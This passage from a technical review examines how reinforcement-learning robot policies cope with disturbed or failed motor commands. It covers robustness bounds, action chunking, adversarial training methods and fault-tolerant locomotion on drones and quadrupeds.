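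The bound is usually much looser on a robot. L is the steepest slope of Q in any state, so a few precarious states determine the bound for all the safe ones. The bound also assumes every error points in the most harmful direction. Suppose a robot can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step and γ is 0.99, so its return cannot exceed 100. If L is 20 and ε is 0.2, the bound allows a loss of 400, which is four times the maximum return and too large to be useful.

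In other cases no finite L exists. Maran and colleagues give an example in which a deviation grows by 15% per step until it reaches a limit. With γ at 0.75, the steepest slope is about 7.27. With γ at 0.9, later rewards count for enough that the slope at one point is infinite. A sufficient condition for a finite L is

γ L_p (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_p limits how strongly a change in the state or action affects the next state, and L_π limits how strongly the policy's command depends on the state. Maran and colleagues call this condition often unrealistic, and the worked system shows how strict it is. With L_p at 1.2 and L_π at 0.7, it holds only if γ is below 0.49, even though the policy halves every deviation. The condition adds the policy's response to the system's own growth, whereas useful feedback subtracts from it.

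A second, weaker bound grows with ε^α, where ε is the size of the disturbance and α is less than 1. It requires only that the dynamics, reward and policy change smoothly and that the states and actions stay within finite ranges. If α is 0.5, making the disturbance four times smaller only halves the bound.

Even this weaker version can fail when the robot falls. Many simulators end an episode when the robot's body drops below a set height. One command may keep the body just above that height while an almost identical one lets it drop just below, which ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward. A bound that shrinks smoothly with ε cannot describe this jump in total reward.

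### Timing within a gait

A walking robot balances more easily when its centre of mass is well inside its support polygon, the area outlined by the feet on the ground. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, argues that an attacker could do more harm with less effort by striking when raised feet shrink this area. However, the experiment it cites combined several kinds of attack, so it does not isolate the effect of timing.

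*Learning Control Policies for Fall prevention and safety in bipedal locomotion* (2022) describes a learned policy that controls an assistive device for a simulated walker subjected to external pushes. The policy was least effective when the push came late in a leg's swing, perhaps because little time remained to place the foot somewhere else. The effect of a false motor command could depend on timing in a different way. During swing it would mainly misplace the foot, while during stance it would change the force that supports the body.

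*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) measured how much each input influenced a learned policy's output during trotting and bounding. The influence of the clock signal, which sets the rhythm of the gait, peaked around the moments when feet landed or lifted off. This result shows how sensitive the policy is to an input, not how much harm a wrong command would cause.

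*Keep on Going* (2025) assumes that humanoid robots are vulnerable mainly at a few critical moments, and trains an adversary that can act at only a limited number of steps. The adversary disturbs both observations and commands, so its effects cannot be attributed to the commands alone. Against the simulated lander described earlier, by contrast, an attack spread over time usually did more harm than a concentrated one.

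*Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) tested each policy in 1,800 trials, with pushes in 36 directions at 50 moments spaced 0.01 seconds apart. Repeating these trials with false torques instead of pushes, and counting falls separately for each moment, would show whether timing matters as much for motor commands as for pushes.

### Coordinated errors and sensitive channels

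If a policy has found the best command, Q is at a peak there, so a very small error barely lowers it. Where Q is smooth, the loss near the peak grows roughly with the square of the error, so coordinated errors can do much more harm than random ones. For example, eight motors might all help to tip the body forwards, with a loss that depends on the square of their combined error. If each error is 0.1 in the same direction, they add up to 0.8, and the square is 0.64. If the directions are random, the square of the sum averages 0.08, an eighth as much.

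The closest experimental test is the comparison by Nie and colleagues, in which errors aimed by an adversary reduced every policy's return more than full-size random errors did. But the adversary could also keep pushing in the same direction for several steps, and the worked system shows that this is harmful even with a single motor. The experiment therefore supports the idea that direction matters, but it does not separate the effect of coordination across joints from that of persistence over time. Shuffling the adversary's errors among the joints at each step would help separate the two.

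The effect of an error also depends on which channel it occurs in. If Q changes by at most L_i per unit of error in channel i, and that error is at most ε_i, the bound becomes the sum of L_iε_i over all channels, divided by 1 − γ. A motor with a small L_i can tolerate a much larger error than one with a large L_i.

Some of the evidence on which channels matter comes from attacks on sensors. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that optimised disturbances to a quadruped's observations concentrated on body orientation and the front legs. They also recurred periodically, possibly in time with the robot's steps. When Li and colleagues attacked a robot arm's camera images, the resulting command errors were concentrated in the gripper and the hand's movement through space. Their attack was designed to change the commands as much as possible,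 not to cause the most harm, so the pattern may only show which commands are easiest to alter through an image. Neither study measured how the effect of an equal error differs between motors.

### Histories that record the wrong action

The record of previous commands that many policies receive becomes false if a fault changes what the motors execute.

Suppose the policy in the worked system receives each measurement one step late. It can estimate the current state from the old measurement and its last command, then respond with −0.7 times the estimate. With a healthy actuator, the estimate is exact. With a bias of 0.1, the estimate omits the bias added to the last command, and the lasting offset rises from 0.2 to 0.34. Under a loss of effectiveness, the lowest effectiveness at which the system remains stable rises from 29% to about 40%. Using the executed action in the estimate, instead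 of the command, would restore both original values.

This explanation has only indirect experimental support. In the fixed-wing flight study, the policy's previous outputs influenced its next command more than any other input did, partly because its training rewarded smooth control. The study did not compare a record of commanded actions with one of executed actions. The false record can even be useful, since a mismatch between the commands and the movement is evidence of a fault. But training only with healthy motors gives a policy no incentive to use that evidence.

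### Acting without looking

Many robot-arm policies output an action chunk, a sequence of commands that the robot executes before the policy receives a new observation. This delays the feedback needed to correct errors. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) describes the result as a growing mismatch between the later commands in the chunk and those the policy would output after a disturbance has moved the robot off its expected path.

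The table shows the effect in the worked system, assuming the policy plans each chunk with a perfect model of the healthy actuator and has no limit on its commands.

| Commands per chunk | Largest lasting deviation with a bias of 0.1 | Actuator effectiveness at which the system is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 29% to 314% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 37% to 205% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 53% to 153% |
| 8 | 1.66 | 77% to 123% |

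With eight commands per chunk, a motor that has lost a quarter of its strength already makes the system unstable.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, simulated twelve manipulation tasks with policies trained by imitation. At many points in each task, Goyal added one small error to a command and measured how far the robot strayed from an undisturbed run. In one version the robot replayed the remaining commands without sensor feedback, and in the other the policy replanned at every step.

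Without replanning, errors often grew and rarely shrank. Goyal tested a lifting task from states along human demonstrations. The error clearly grew in 69.7% of these states over the first eight steps and in 21.1% over 24 steps, and it didn't clearly shrink in any of them. Most of the growth came early and then levelled off, whereas an uncorrected error in the worked system grows by 20% at every step. The table may therefore exaggerate the harm from long chunks. But Goyal tested single errors, and a persistent fault adds a new one at every step.

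Replanning helped less than the worked system suggests. It often slowed the growth of an error but hardly ever made a clearly growing error clearly shrink. Goyal attributes this to demonstrations teaching a policy little about how to recover once it has drifted, which limits the use of frequent observation.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that imitation-learned policies often perform best when they execute an intermediate number of commands between observations, whereas the best reinforcement-learned policies replan as fast as possible. The best number also changes during a task. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) chooses longer sequences while an arm moves freely and shorter ones while it grasps or places an object. An arm moving through empty space has time to correct a false command after the next observation, but if the gripper opens too early, the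 object may already have fallen by then.

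## Does training against disturbances make policies robust?

Training against disturbed commands usually makes a policy more robust, but the gain varies with the robot and with the disturbances used in training. Policies trained with Nie and colleagues' defence still lost 25% to 83% of their return under the strongest adversary they tested. The methods below differ mainly in whether they choose the training disturbances at random, with a second learned policy, or by searching for the worst command.

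### Random noise and randomised motors

The simplest method adds a random error to every command during training. Nie and colleagues included it as a baseline, with the same kind of random noise they used in their tests.

Injected noise differs from the noise that algorithms add to explore. When an algorithm explores, it records the noisy command as its action, so it can still learn the value of an exact command. Injected noise alters the policy's command after it is recorded, so the value the algorithm learns for that command is an average over the resulting errors.

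Training with random noise optimizes average reward, so it can favor a command that fails under attack. Suppose one command yields a reward of 10 if the error stays below 0.18 and zero otherwise, while a more cautious command yields 8 whatever the error. With random errors of up to 0.2, the first command averages 9, so training favors it. An adversary with the same limit would always choose an error above 0.18, reducing the command's reward to zero.

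Noise training had mixed results. On the Ant, it raised TD3's return under the strongest adversary from 719 to 2130. On the HalfCheetah it made almost no difference (2902 against 2941), and on Walker2d it lowered PPO's return from 1319 to 899. The noise-trained TD3 policies for the Ant did worse than ordinary ones even under random noise, which they had been trained to handle.

Domain randomisation produces longer-lasting errors because the simulator draws new physical properties, such as friction or motor strength, for each episode and usually keeps them fixed throughout. In the formula a' = clip(Λa + b), it would draw Λ and b once per episode. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, warn that too much randomisation can significantly degrade performance, and that randomisation does not target a policy's particular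 weaknesses.

The system from the previous section, x' = 1.2x + u, shows how a wide range causes harm. If large commands carry no penalty, the best response with a healthy motor is u = −1.2x, which removes any deviation in one step. If the motor's effectiveness instead varies evenly between 60% and 100%, the response that minimizes the average squared deviation one step later is about u = −1.47x. With a healthy motor, this response overshoots and leaves a deviation 27% as large as before.

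Widening the range of motor strengths to 20–100% changes the response to about −1.74x, and the healthy motor now leaves 54% of the deviation after one step. The deviation left by a motor at 20% strength falls only slightly, from 91% to 85%. A policy with memory could avoid much of this compromise by estimating its motor's strength.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced random disturbances with a second policy that learns where the first is weak. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, and training alternates between the two:

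1. The adversary stays fixed while the robot's policy learns to raise its return.
2. The robot's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower that return.
3. Both steps repeat until neither policy improves much.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy that faces a fixed opponent may learn to beat only that one.

This adversary pushes on parts of the robot's body, such as the Hopper's foot or both of Walker2d's feet, and does not change the motor commands. Pinto and colleagues reason that errors in a simulator act like extra forces, so a policy that withstands the forces should also withstand the errors. But an outside force can change the path of a hopping robot's centre of mass while the robot is in the air, which a false motor command cannot do. The learned adversary pushed horizontally against the robot's motion at exactly those moments.

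Adversarial training barely reduced performance without disturbances. The best adversarially trained policy scored 8% higher than the best ordinary policy on Walker2d, 7% higher on HalfCheetah, and about 1% lower on Hopper and a simulated swimmer. Adversarially trained policies did better against newly trained adversaries, and when the body's mass or the ground's friction differed from the training values.

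*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) later tested this approach on commands. Training against a single adversary protected policies fairly well from simple action noise. Training against a group of adversaries and updating only the most harmful few gave better protection from newly trained adversaries. Updating the whole group worked badly, even against that group's most harmful member.

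### An adversary that changes the commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary access to the commands themselves. They defined two versions, in which ā is the adversary's command and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets its power. In the probabilistic version, the adversary sometimes takes over completely:

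a' = a with probability 1 − α, or ā with probability α

In the noisy version, the executed action is always a mixture:

a' = (1 − α)a + αā

In both versions, the policy π has to maximise its return against the adversary policy π̄ that lowers it most:

max over π, min over π̄, of E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Suppose α is 0.1, commands range from −1 to 1, and the robot receives 50 commands a second. The probabilistic adversary replaces about five commands a second with any command it chooses, including full power in the wrong direction, but it controls any given three steps in a row only 0.1% of the time. The noisy adversary acts at every step, but it can only change a command of 0.5 to a value between 0.35 and 0.55. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to an effectiveness of 0.9 with a bias of up to 0.1 that the adversary chooses. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic adversary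 to a sudden push and the noisy adversary to a change in the robot's mass.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) continues the theory of the probabilistic version, in which an adversary takes over with at most a fixed probability. Unlike ε, which limits how much commands change, this budget limits how often they change.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has a best policy that gives the same command in the same state, while in the noisy version the best policy may have to choose commands at random. Suppose α is 0.5 and the reward is the size of the executed action, |a'|. In the noisy version, an adversary that knows the policy will command 1 answers with −1, so the reward is zero. If the policy picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Randomizing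 helps only if the adversary must choose before it learns the command. An attacker who intercepts each command on the communication bus could cancel it every time.

Tessler and colleagues implemented both versions with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm that TD3 improves on. One network learns the policy, a second learns the adversary, and a third estimates the Q-function of the two acting together. They tested the trained policies by changing the robot's mass and by replacing some of the commands with random ones. In most of the simulated tasks, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. The main exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for this task, or that settings tuned on the Hopper did not suit it.

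Training an adversary against the finished policy is a harder test than these. Nie and colleagues ran that test six years later and got much worse results, even without disturbance. For each test, they report the higher score of the two methods. On the Ant with no disturbance, that score was 705, compared with 5548 for ordinary TD3. Undisturbed return was also lower than TD3's on the HalfCheetah (by 85%), Walker2d (by 34%) and the Hopper (by 9%).

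Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on the Hopper, the robot with the smallest loss. Nie and colleagues used those recommended settings for every robot but tuned their own method for each task. They also do not state which base algorithm they used for the baseline. If it was DDPG, as in the original work, some of the gap could come from DDPG being weaker than TD3 even without an adversary. Running ordinary DDPG as well would show whether it does.

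The comparison is therefore good evidence that these methods can fail with settings chosen for another robot, but much weaker evidence that training alongside an adversary necessarily ruins nominal performance. Tessler and colleagues had themselves found that slight changes to the settings could radically change the noisy method's results.

### Searching for the worst command during training

A learned adversary may miss the policy's weaknesses, so other methods search for a harmful command directly. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) applied the myopic attack of Lee and colleagues at every step of training, repeating its gradient steps until the command changed little from one to the next. The policy learned from the results as usual.

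The Lunar Lander policies trained for 15,000 episodes. One version of the attack concentrates the disturbance on the more sensitive thruster, and the other spreads it over both.

| Training | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 (concentrated), 0.60 (spread) |
| Against the concentrated attack | 2.21 | 2.39 (concentrated) |
| Against the spread attack | 1.74 | 2.00 (spread) |

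A score above 2.5 means the lander landed and shut off its engines. Between 1 and 2.5, it landed but kept firing its engines, and below 1 it crashed or flew away. The spread attack was harder to learn from, and scores took about 9,000 episodes to stabilise instead of 4,500.

Both defended policies averaged higher scores under attack than without it. They had never trained without the attack, so they may have learned to compensate for it and kept doing so when it was absent. For example, in the system x' = 1.2x + u, where x' is the next state, the policy u = −0.7x − 0.1 exactly cancels a constant bias of 0.1 added to u. Without the bias, the same policy makes the state settle at −0.2 instead of 0. Mixing undisturbed episodes into training would discourage this.

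Tan and colleagues tested each defended policy with the same kind of attack used in its training. That attack uses the policy's own action probabilities to choose the direction of the disturbance, so a policy could withstand it just because those probabilities had become a poor guide to reward. A separately trained adversary would have been a harder test.

The defence that Nie and colleagues propose uses the worst-case Q-function described earlier, Q_adv, which assumes that the adversary will go on disturbing later commands. Their TD3 version trains this function alongside an ordinary Q-function and adjusts the policy to

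maximise E[ ω Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ*) ]

Here a is the policy's command and δ* is the most harmful disturbance within the budget. The weight ω, between 0.4 and 0.6 in the experiments, balances nominal performance against robustness. The harmful disturbances are used only in the calculation and are not applied to the simulated robot during training.

The policy changes that improve nominal performance can conflict with those that improve robustness. Suppose the change that most improves nominal performance is (1, 0) and the one that most improves robustness is (−1, 1). Their average, (0, 0.5), does not improve nominal performance. Nie and colleagues remove the part of each change that opposes the other, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The average is then (0.25, 0.75), which improves both. On the Ant, this step raised TD3's undisturbed return from 5587 to 6228 and its return under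 the strongest adversary from 2127 to 2853.

In a simple maze, an ordinary TD3 policy steered a ball along a short path close to the wall, where a small error could cause a collision. A policy trained with the method kept the ball farther from the walls.

The table compares the defences that Nie and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the return without disturbance, then the return under the strongest adversary.

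| Robot and algorithm | No defence | Random noise in training | Methods of Tessler and colleagues | Method of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TD3 | 5548 → 719 | 5330 → 2130 | 705 → 56 | 6228 → 2853 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3953 → 740 | 3830 → 1064 | 2616 → 1070 | 4725 → 1172 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3155 → 621 | 2887 → 778 | 2865 → 806 | 3618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9745 → 2941 | 11167 → 2902 | 1461 → 676 | 12088 → 3228 |
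| Ant, PPO | 2964 → −114 | 2760 → 58 | Not tested | 3135 → 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4324 → 1319 | 4366 → 899 | Not tested | 4705 → 1936 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3180 → 1473 | 3108 → 1773 | Not tested | 3413 → 2575 |

Their method has the highest scores in every row, but the improvement under the strongest adversary is clear in only some of them. For TD3 on the Ant and PPO on the Hopper, the improvement is large compared with the variation between training runs. For TD3 on Walker2d, the gain of 432 is about the size of its standard error. The defended HalfCheetah kept a slightly smaller share of its return than the undefended one (27% against 30%) and scored higher only because its return before the attack was higher.

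The method worked much better against an adversary with an ordinary Q-function. Under this attack, the defended TD3 policy's score on Walker2d fell from 4725 to 4006, while the undefended policy's fell from 3953 to 1938. The defended policy can evidently resist disturbances that do immediate harm, but it has more trouble with an adversary that plans several steps ahead.

One possible reason is that the adversary in the training calculation differs from the one in the test. During training, the robot moves without an adversary, so Q_adv learns little about the awkward states that a persistent adversary would force the robot into. For the test, Nie and colleagues trained a new Q_adv on states that the robot reached under attack. Another possible reason is that no policy can do much better on Walker2d with disturbances this large. Letting the adversary act in some training episodes would help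 distinguish these explanations.

The searches for δ* make training slower. On Walker2d, a million steps took 5.41 hours instead of 1.87. However, the defended policy matched ordinary TD3's undisturbed return in about half as many steps, which took 2.70 hours.

### Adversaries that are too strong to learn from

A stronger training adversary is useful only if the policy can still counteract it. In the system x' = 1.2x + u, with commands limited to between −1 and 1, the policy can recover from any deviation below 4.5 if the adversary can add 0.1. If the adversary can add 1, it can cancel every command, and no deviation is recoverable. All policies then fail in much the same way, so the reward does little to show which is better.

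Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that very large forces made learning unstable. Tessler and colleagues found that performance fell when they updated the adversary more often than the policy. Even an adversary with reasonable limits can learn faster than the policy, which, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper adds that letting an adversary disturb only the commands restrains it automatically, but prepares a policy better for errors in its actions than for lasting changes in the robot's dynamics.

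One remedy is to start with a weak adversary. *LiRA* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. In an experiment on a real robot, it kept disturbances near the normal noise level for the first half of training, while the robot learned its basic dynamics. It then strengthened them. After 80 minutes, the robot had learned to respond to a large disturbance by lowering its stiffness and walking in the direction of the push. The experiment used simulated outside forces instead of altered commands.

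Another remedy is to make the adversary choose its moments. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that constant disturbance wastes effort on states in which a humanoid is stable. It also teaches the policy to expect an attack at all times and to move too cautiously. Their adversary therefore decides at each step whether to act (b_t = 1) or wait (b_t = 0), and pays a price κ whenever it acts:

maximise E[ R_0 + R_1 + … + R_T ] − κ(b_0 + b_1 + … + b_T)

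Here R_t is the adversary's reward, which is high when the robot falls. With κ at 5, a disturbance that raises the expected total by 8 is worthwhile, but one that raises it by 2 is not.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues reward their adversary for making the robot fall as well as for lowering its return. They argue that an adversary trained only to lower the return can stop improving, so that the policy learns to resist only weak attacks. They trained the adversary and the policy alternately, and report that a real Unitree G1 humanoid then crossed difficult terrain and followed fast whole-body movements more reliably. Because the adversary also disturbed observations, this result does not show how much better the policy handles false commands alone.

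### When does robustness cost nominal performance?

Without disturbances, a policy from robust training cannot outperform the best possible policy for those conditions. When a defended policy scores higher than an ordinary one without disturbances, as in most of the experiments above, ordinary training must have failed to find that best policy. The disturbances then help by making the policy try a wider range of actions during training. Tessler and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. With the probabilistic adversary, their method outperformed the baseline on the Hopper even without added exploration noise, and most of its benefit disappeared when the adversary no longer acted during data collection.

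The noisy version, by contrast, kept most of its benefit without the adversary's exploration. Tessler and colleagues suggest that its objective acts as regularisation, discouraging a policy from depending on overly precise commands. In either case, the size of the improvement depends on how good the ordinary policy was, and training that policy for longer or tuning it better might remove the improvement.

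Training against disturbances lowers undisturbed performance when the best undisturbed behaviour leaves little room for error, like the path beside the maze wall. In these experiments, the loss was small or absent when the researchers tuned the budget to the robot and the policy could still learn good undisturbed behaviour. It was larger when the attack was always present and hard to counter. For example, training against the spread attack on Lunar Lander lowered the undisturbed score by 21%. The worst losses occurred with settings taken from another robot.

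Nie and colleagues' weight ω gives designers some control over this balance. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a value of 0.6 worked better against weak disturbances and 0.4 against strong ones, so designers have to choose ω based on how strong they expect disturbances to be.

### Does the protection transfer to other disturbances?

Policies trained against strong disturbances usually also withstand weaker ones of the same kind. The TD3 policies that Nie and colleagues defended all lost less than a tenth of their return under random noise. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), a simulated robot's policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its joints became significantly more robust to both the adversary and random noise. Training against weaker disturbances does not reliably protect against stronger ones, as the noise-trained policies showed.

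Training against disturbances also protects policies from somewhat larger disturbances than those used in training. Nie and colleagues trained TD3 policies for Walker2d with a disturbance limit (ε) of 0.2 and tested them at four values of ε.

| ε in the test | Defended, ordinary Q-function | Defended, worst-case Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4709 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 4006 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | 2318 | 827 |
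| 0.4 | 941 | 351 |

Against attacks using the ordinary Q-function, the defended policy tolerates a budget roughly 0.1 larger than the undefended policy did in the scores given earlier. For example, it scored 2318 at a budget of 0.3, while the undefended policy scored 1938 at 0.2. Its return still drops steeply, but at a larger disturbance. Against attacks using the worst-case Q-function, return falls sharply between 0.1 and 0.2, so the policy has little margin even at the budget it trained for.

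Training against one kind of disturbance can also help somewhat with another. Policies trained against outside forces coped better with changed mass and friction, and policies trained against altered commands coped better with changed mass. However, these changes in mass and friction are moderate and leave every motor working.

A failed actuator is a much larger disturbance. If the policy commands 0.8 and the motor is dead, δ is −0.8, four times the budget that Nie and colleagues used for Walker2d. The probabilistic adversary of Tessler and colleagues can cause an error that large, but rarely for more than a step or two, whereas a dead motor does not recover. Jo and colleagues' results with robot arms are another reason for caution, because a locked joint changed the robot's movement differently than noisy commands did. None of the adversaries described here disabled a motor for a whole episode,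 so their results do not show whether the policies would keep a robot moving after such a failure.

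## Can a policy keep moving after an actuator fails?

A robot can often keep moving after an actuator fails if the remaining actuators are strong enough and the policy has learned to use them differently. A four-legged robot with a failed knee motor can walk on three legs, and a drone that has lost a rotor can stay in the air while spinning. Policies trained only on healthy hardware perform much worse after a failure. In simulated flights in *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), such a policy completed 69% of courses when one rotor lost 30% of its thrust, 11% at a 45% loss and none at a 60% loss.

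### Tolerating, inferring or diagnosing a fault

Researchers prepare policies for failures in three main ways:

- They train one policy on many faults without telling it which fault has occurred. The policy has to find behaviour that works acceptably for all of them.
- They give the policy a history of its commands and movements, so that it can infer the fault and change its behaviour.
- They add a diagnosis module, which identifies the fault and either informs the policy or chooses among several specialised ones.

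Inference and diagnosis overlap, because a diagnosis module often works from the same history.

The system x' = 1.2x + u from the previous sections shows why a history helps. Suppose x is 1 and the policy commands −1.2, which should bring x to 0, but the motor delivers only a fraction λ of each command and x ends up at 0.48. Then 1.2 − 1.2λ = 0.48, so λ is 0.6. The policy can now divide its commands by 0.6. It commands −0.96, the motor delivers −0.576, and x reaches 0.

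This only works while the policy is using the motor. When λ is 0, larger commands can't help and other motors have to do the work, which on a walking robot usually means a different gait.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues compared a tolerant policy with an inferring one on a drone with one weak rotor. The inferring policy has an encoder, a second network trained to compress recent flight data into six numbers that help predict the drone's next movement and reward. Both policies trained on thrust losses of up to 50%. The tolerant policy still completed more than 96% of courses at losses of up to 45%, so inferring the fault could have raised the success rate only slightly. At a 60% loss, which is beyond the training range, the tolerant policy completed 31% of courses and the inferring policy more than 70%. The researchers also flew the inferring policy on a real drone with losses of up to 70%.

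A tolerant policy can also be slow. One test changed the drone's mass instead of weakening a rotor. A 260-gram drone flew a course with a sharp turn in 2.63 seconds with the tolerant policy, 1.56 seconds with the inferring policy, and 1.54 seconds with a policy trained for exactly that mass. The tolerant policy used high throttle less often because the same behaviour also had to keep heavier drones stable.

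The inferring policy may have more trouble with a rotor that weakens in mid-flight, because most of its recorded data would at first come from a healthy drone. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) covers milder faults, in which one motor runs at 80% to 90% of its commanded speed. Thrust is proportional to the square of speed, so the rotor loses 36% of its thrust in the worst of these faults.

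### Teacher-student training

A simulator knows exactly which joint has failed, but a real robot usually doesn't. Teacher-student training uses the simulator's knowledge to produce a policy that can do without it:

1. The simulator weakens or disables joints at random. A teacher policy receives privileged information, meaning data that the real robot cannot measure, such as a list of the failed joints.
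2. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning. Because it receives the fault as an input, it can learn a different gait for each fault.
3. A student network receives only what the robot's own sensors can supply, usually with a short history of past readings and commands.
4. In the same simulated situations, the training software compares the student's command with the teacher's and adjusts the student to

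   minimise E[ ‖a_student − a_teacher‖² ]

5. The robot runs the student alone. The student's network no longer changes, but its commands do, because a fault changes the history it receives.

In some versions, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the fault instead of its commands.

The student cannot always copy the teacher, because the teacher can react the moment a joint fails, while the student must first observe an unexpected movement. Until then, several faults may fit the student's past observations. If two faults are equally likely and the teacher would command 0.8 for one and −0.4 for the other, the student minimizes its average squared error by commanding 0.2, which may not work for either fault.

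### Earlier approaches

A damaged robot can also search for a new way of moving. In trial-and-error adaptation, it tries different movements, measures how well each one works and keeps the best. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) cites *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) as early evidence that robots can recover from damage by discovering movements that compensate for it. Unlike training for a fixed set of failures, this search has the advantage of not requiring engineers to foresee the fault. But it takes time, and a bad trial may end in a fall. That may be acceptable for a walking robot on safe ground, but not for a drone that has just lost a rotor.

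Early learned policies for damaged robots received the fault as an input, even though a real robot rarely has that information. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking* (Kim, Shin and Kim, 2024) disabled joints at random during training and added a network that estimates the joints' condition. *AcL* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) taught a student policy several behaviours, each suited to a different fault.

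According to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, most such experiments used small quadrupeds on flat or mildly uneven ground. Several methods, including random joint masking, also encouraged the robot to step at a constant rhythm, which limits how it can redistribute its weight after a fault.

### A 68 kg quadruped with an unpowered joint

The same 2026 paper tests a policy that controls its own rhythm on Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped with twelve joints. A heavy robot has less torque to spare and cannot step as quickly, so it is less able to save itself with a burst of fast steps. Its policy outputs twelve target angles and one extra value, a_ν, which sets the gait frequency in cycles per second:

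ν = 1.25 + 1.25 a_ν

An output of 0.4, for example, raises the frequency from 1.25 to 1.75 cycles per second.

The training combines the teacher and student stages into one. It uses two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future reward and is used only during training. The critic receives the privileged information, including which joints have failed, and compresses it into 32 numbers. The actor compresses its last three sensor readings into another 32 numbers. Training penalises the difference between the two sets, so the actor learns to infer the privileged information from its sensor readings.

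In each 20-second training episode, one random joint weakened at a random moment and stayed weak. The first faults left a joint with 25% of its torque. Whenever a simulated robot followed its speed commands well enough without falling, the next fault in that joint left it with 1.25 percentage points less torque. A joint therefore needed at least 20 successful episodes before a fault removed all its torque. The reward for keeping to the rhythm ignored the faulty leg, so the policy could learn its own way of using that leg.

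The researchers tested the trained policies on 1,024 simulated robots. Each robot lost power in a random joint after five seconds and had to keep moving for another 20 seconds. They compared the full method with a version that had no sensor history, a version without the penalty that aligned the two sets of numbers, and an "oracle" that received the exact fault. The full method came closest to the oracle. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle.

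Adding a single earlier reading gave most of the benefit of history. Extending the history to three, five or seven readings helped little. This fits the worked example, where the state before and after one command was enough to work out the motor's strength. A slight weakness might need a longer history, because sensor noise could hide its effect on any one step.

When a knee failed, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, but when a hip joint failed, the affected leg could still help with balance. In a test on flat ground with a failed front knee, the robot stepped faster while one leg supported the body and slower while two did. A policy without control over the stepping rhythm also made the robot walk on three legs, but the feet touched the ground irregularly and the joints accelerated more sharply. The two policies had different rewards for foot movement, which may explain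 part of the difference. The experiments included no light robot, so they do not test the paper's argument that heavy robots need this ability more.

On flat ground, the real Kyon kept walking after its rear-left knee lost power. The paper reports no success rate over repeated hardware trials. In a second simulator, the robot also climbed stairs with 10-centimetre steps and slopes of up to 13 degrees. In simulation, the policy received a height map of the ground around each foot, but the real robot had no system to produce one, so the researchers set that input to zero.

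### Separate experts for a Unitree Go2

Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, used a diagnosis module with specialised policies on a Unitree Go2, a much smaller quadruped. The module, a fault-detection network, uses recent sensor history to select one of four expert networks, each trained for one condition: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, or two failed hind legs. A leg counts as failed if any of its motors fails.

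Each condition has its own expert and its own reward. With one failed leg, the robot earns a reward for keeping its centre of mass above the area between its healthy feet. With both hind legs failed, it no longer loses reward for touching the ground with its body, because it has to drag itself.

Turrisi and colleagues compared the experts with a single PPO policy on 8,192 simulated robots. The two performed similarly without a fault. When one leg failed, the experts earned more reward, and their advantage was largest when both hind legs failed. A single network has to learn both trotting and dragging the body with the front legs, which have little in common.

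The researchers also shrank the networks from 128 units per layer to 32. The small experts still performed about as well as the large single policy. Together, the four small experts have fewer weights than the large policy, so extra capacity does not explain this result. The diagnosis might explain part of it, because the researchers do not say whether the single policy also received it. Testing a single policy that receives the diagnosis would show how much the separate experts add.

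On the real Go2, the researchers ran the conditions one after another:

1. The healthy robot crossed rocky ground.
2. They switched off both hind legs, and the robot dragged itself back to the start over flat ground.
3. They restored the hind legs and then disabled only the left one. The robot crossed the rocks again on three legs.

Dragging also interferes with the robot's state estimator, because standard methods of estimating speed rely on assumptions about which parts of the robot touch the ground. Turrisi and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate speed, using simulated robots with the same faults.

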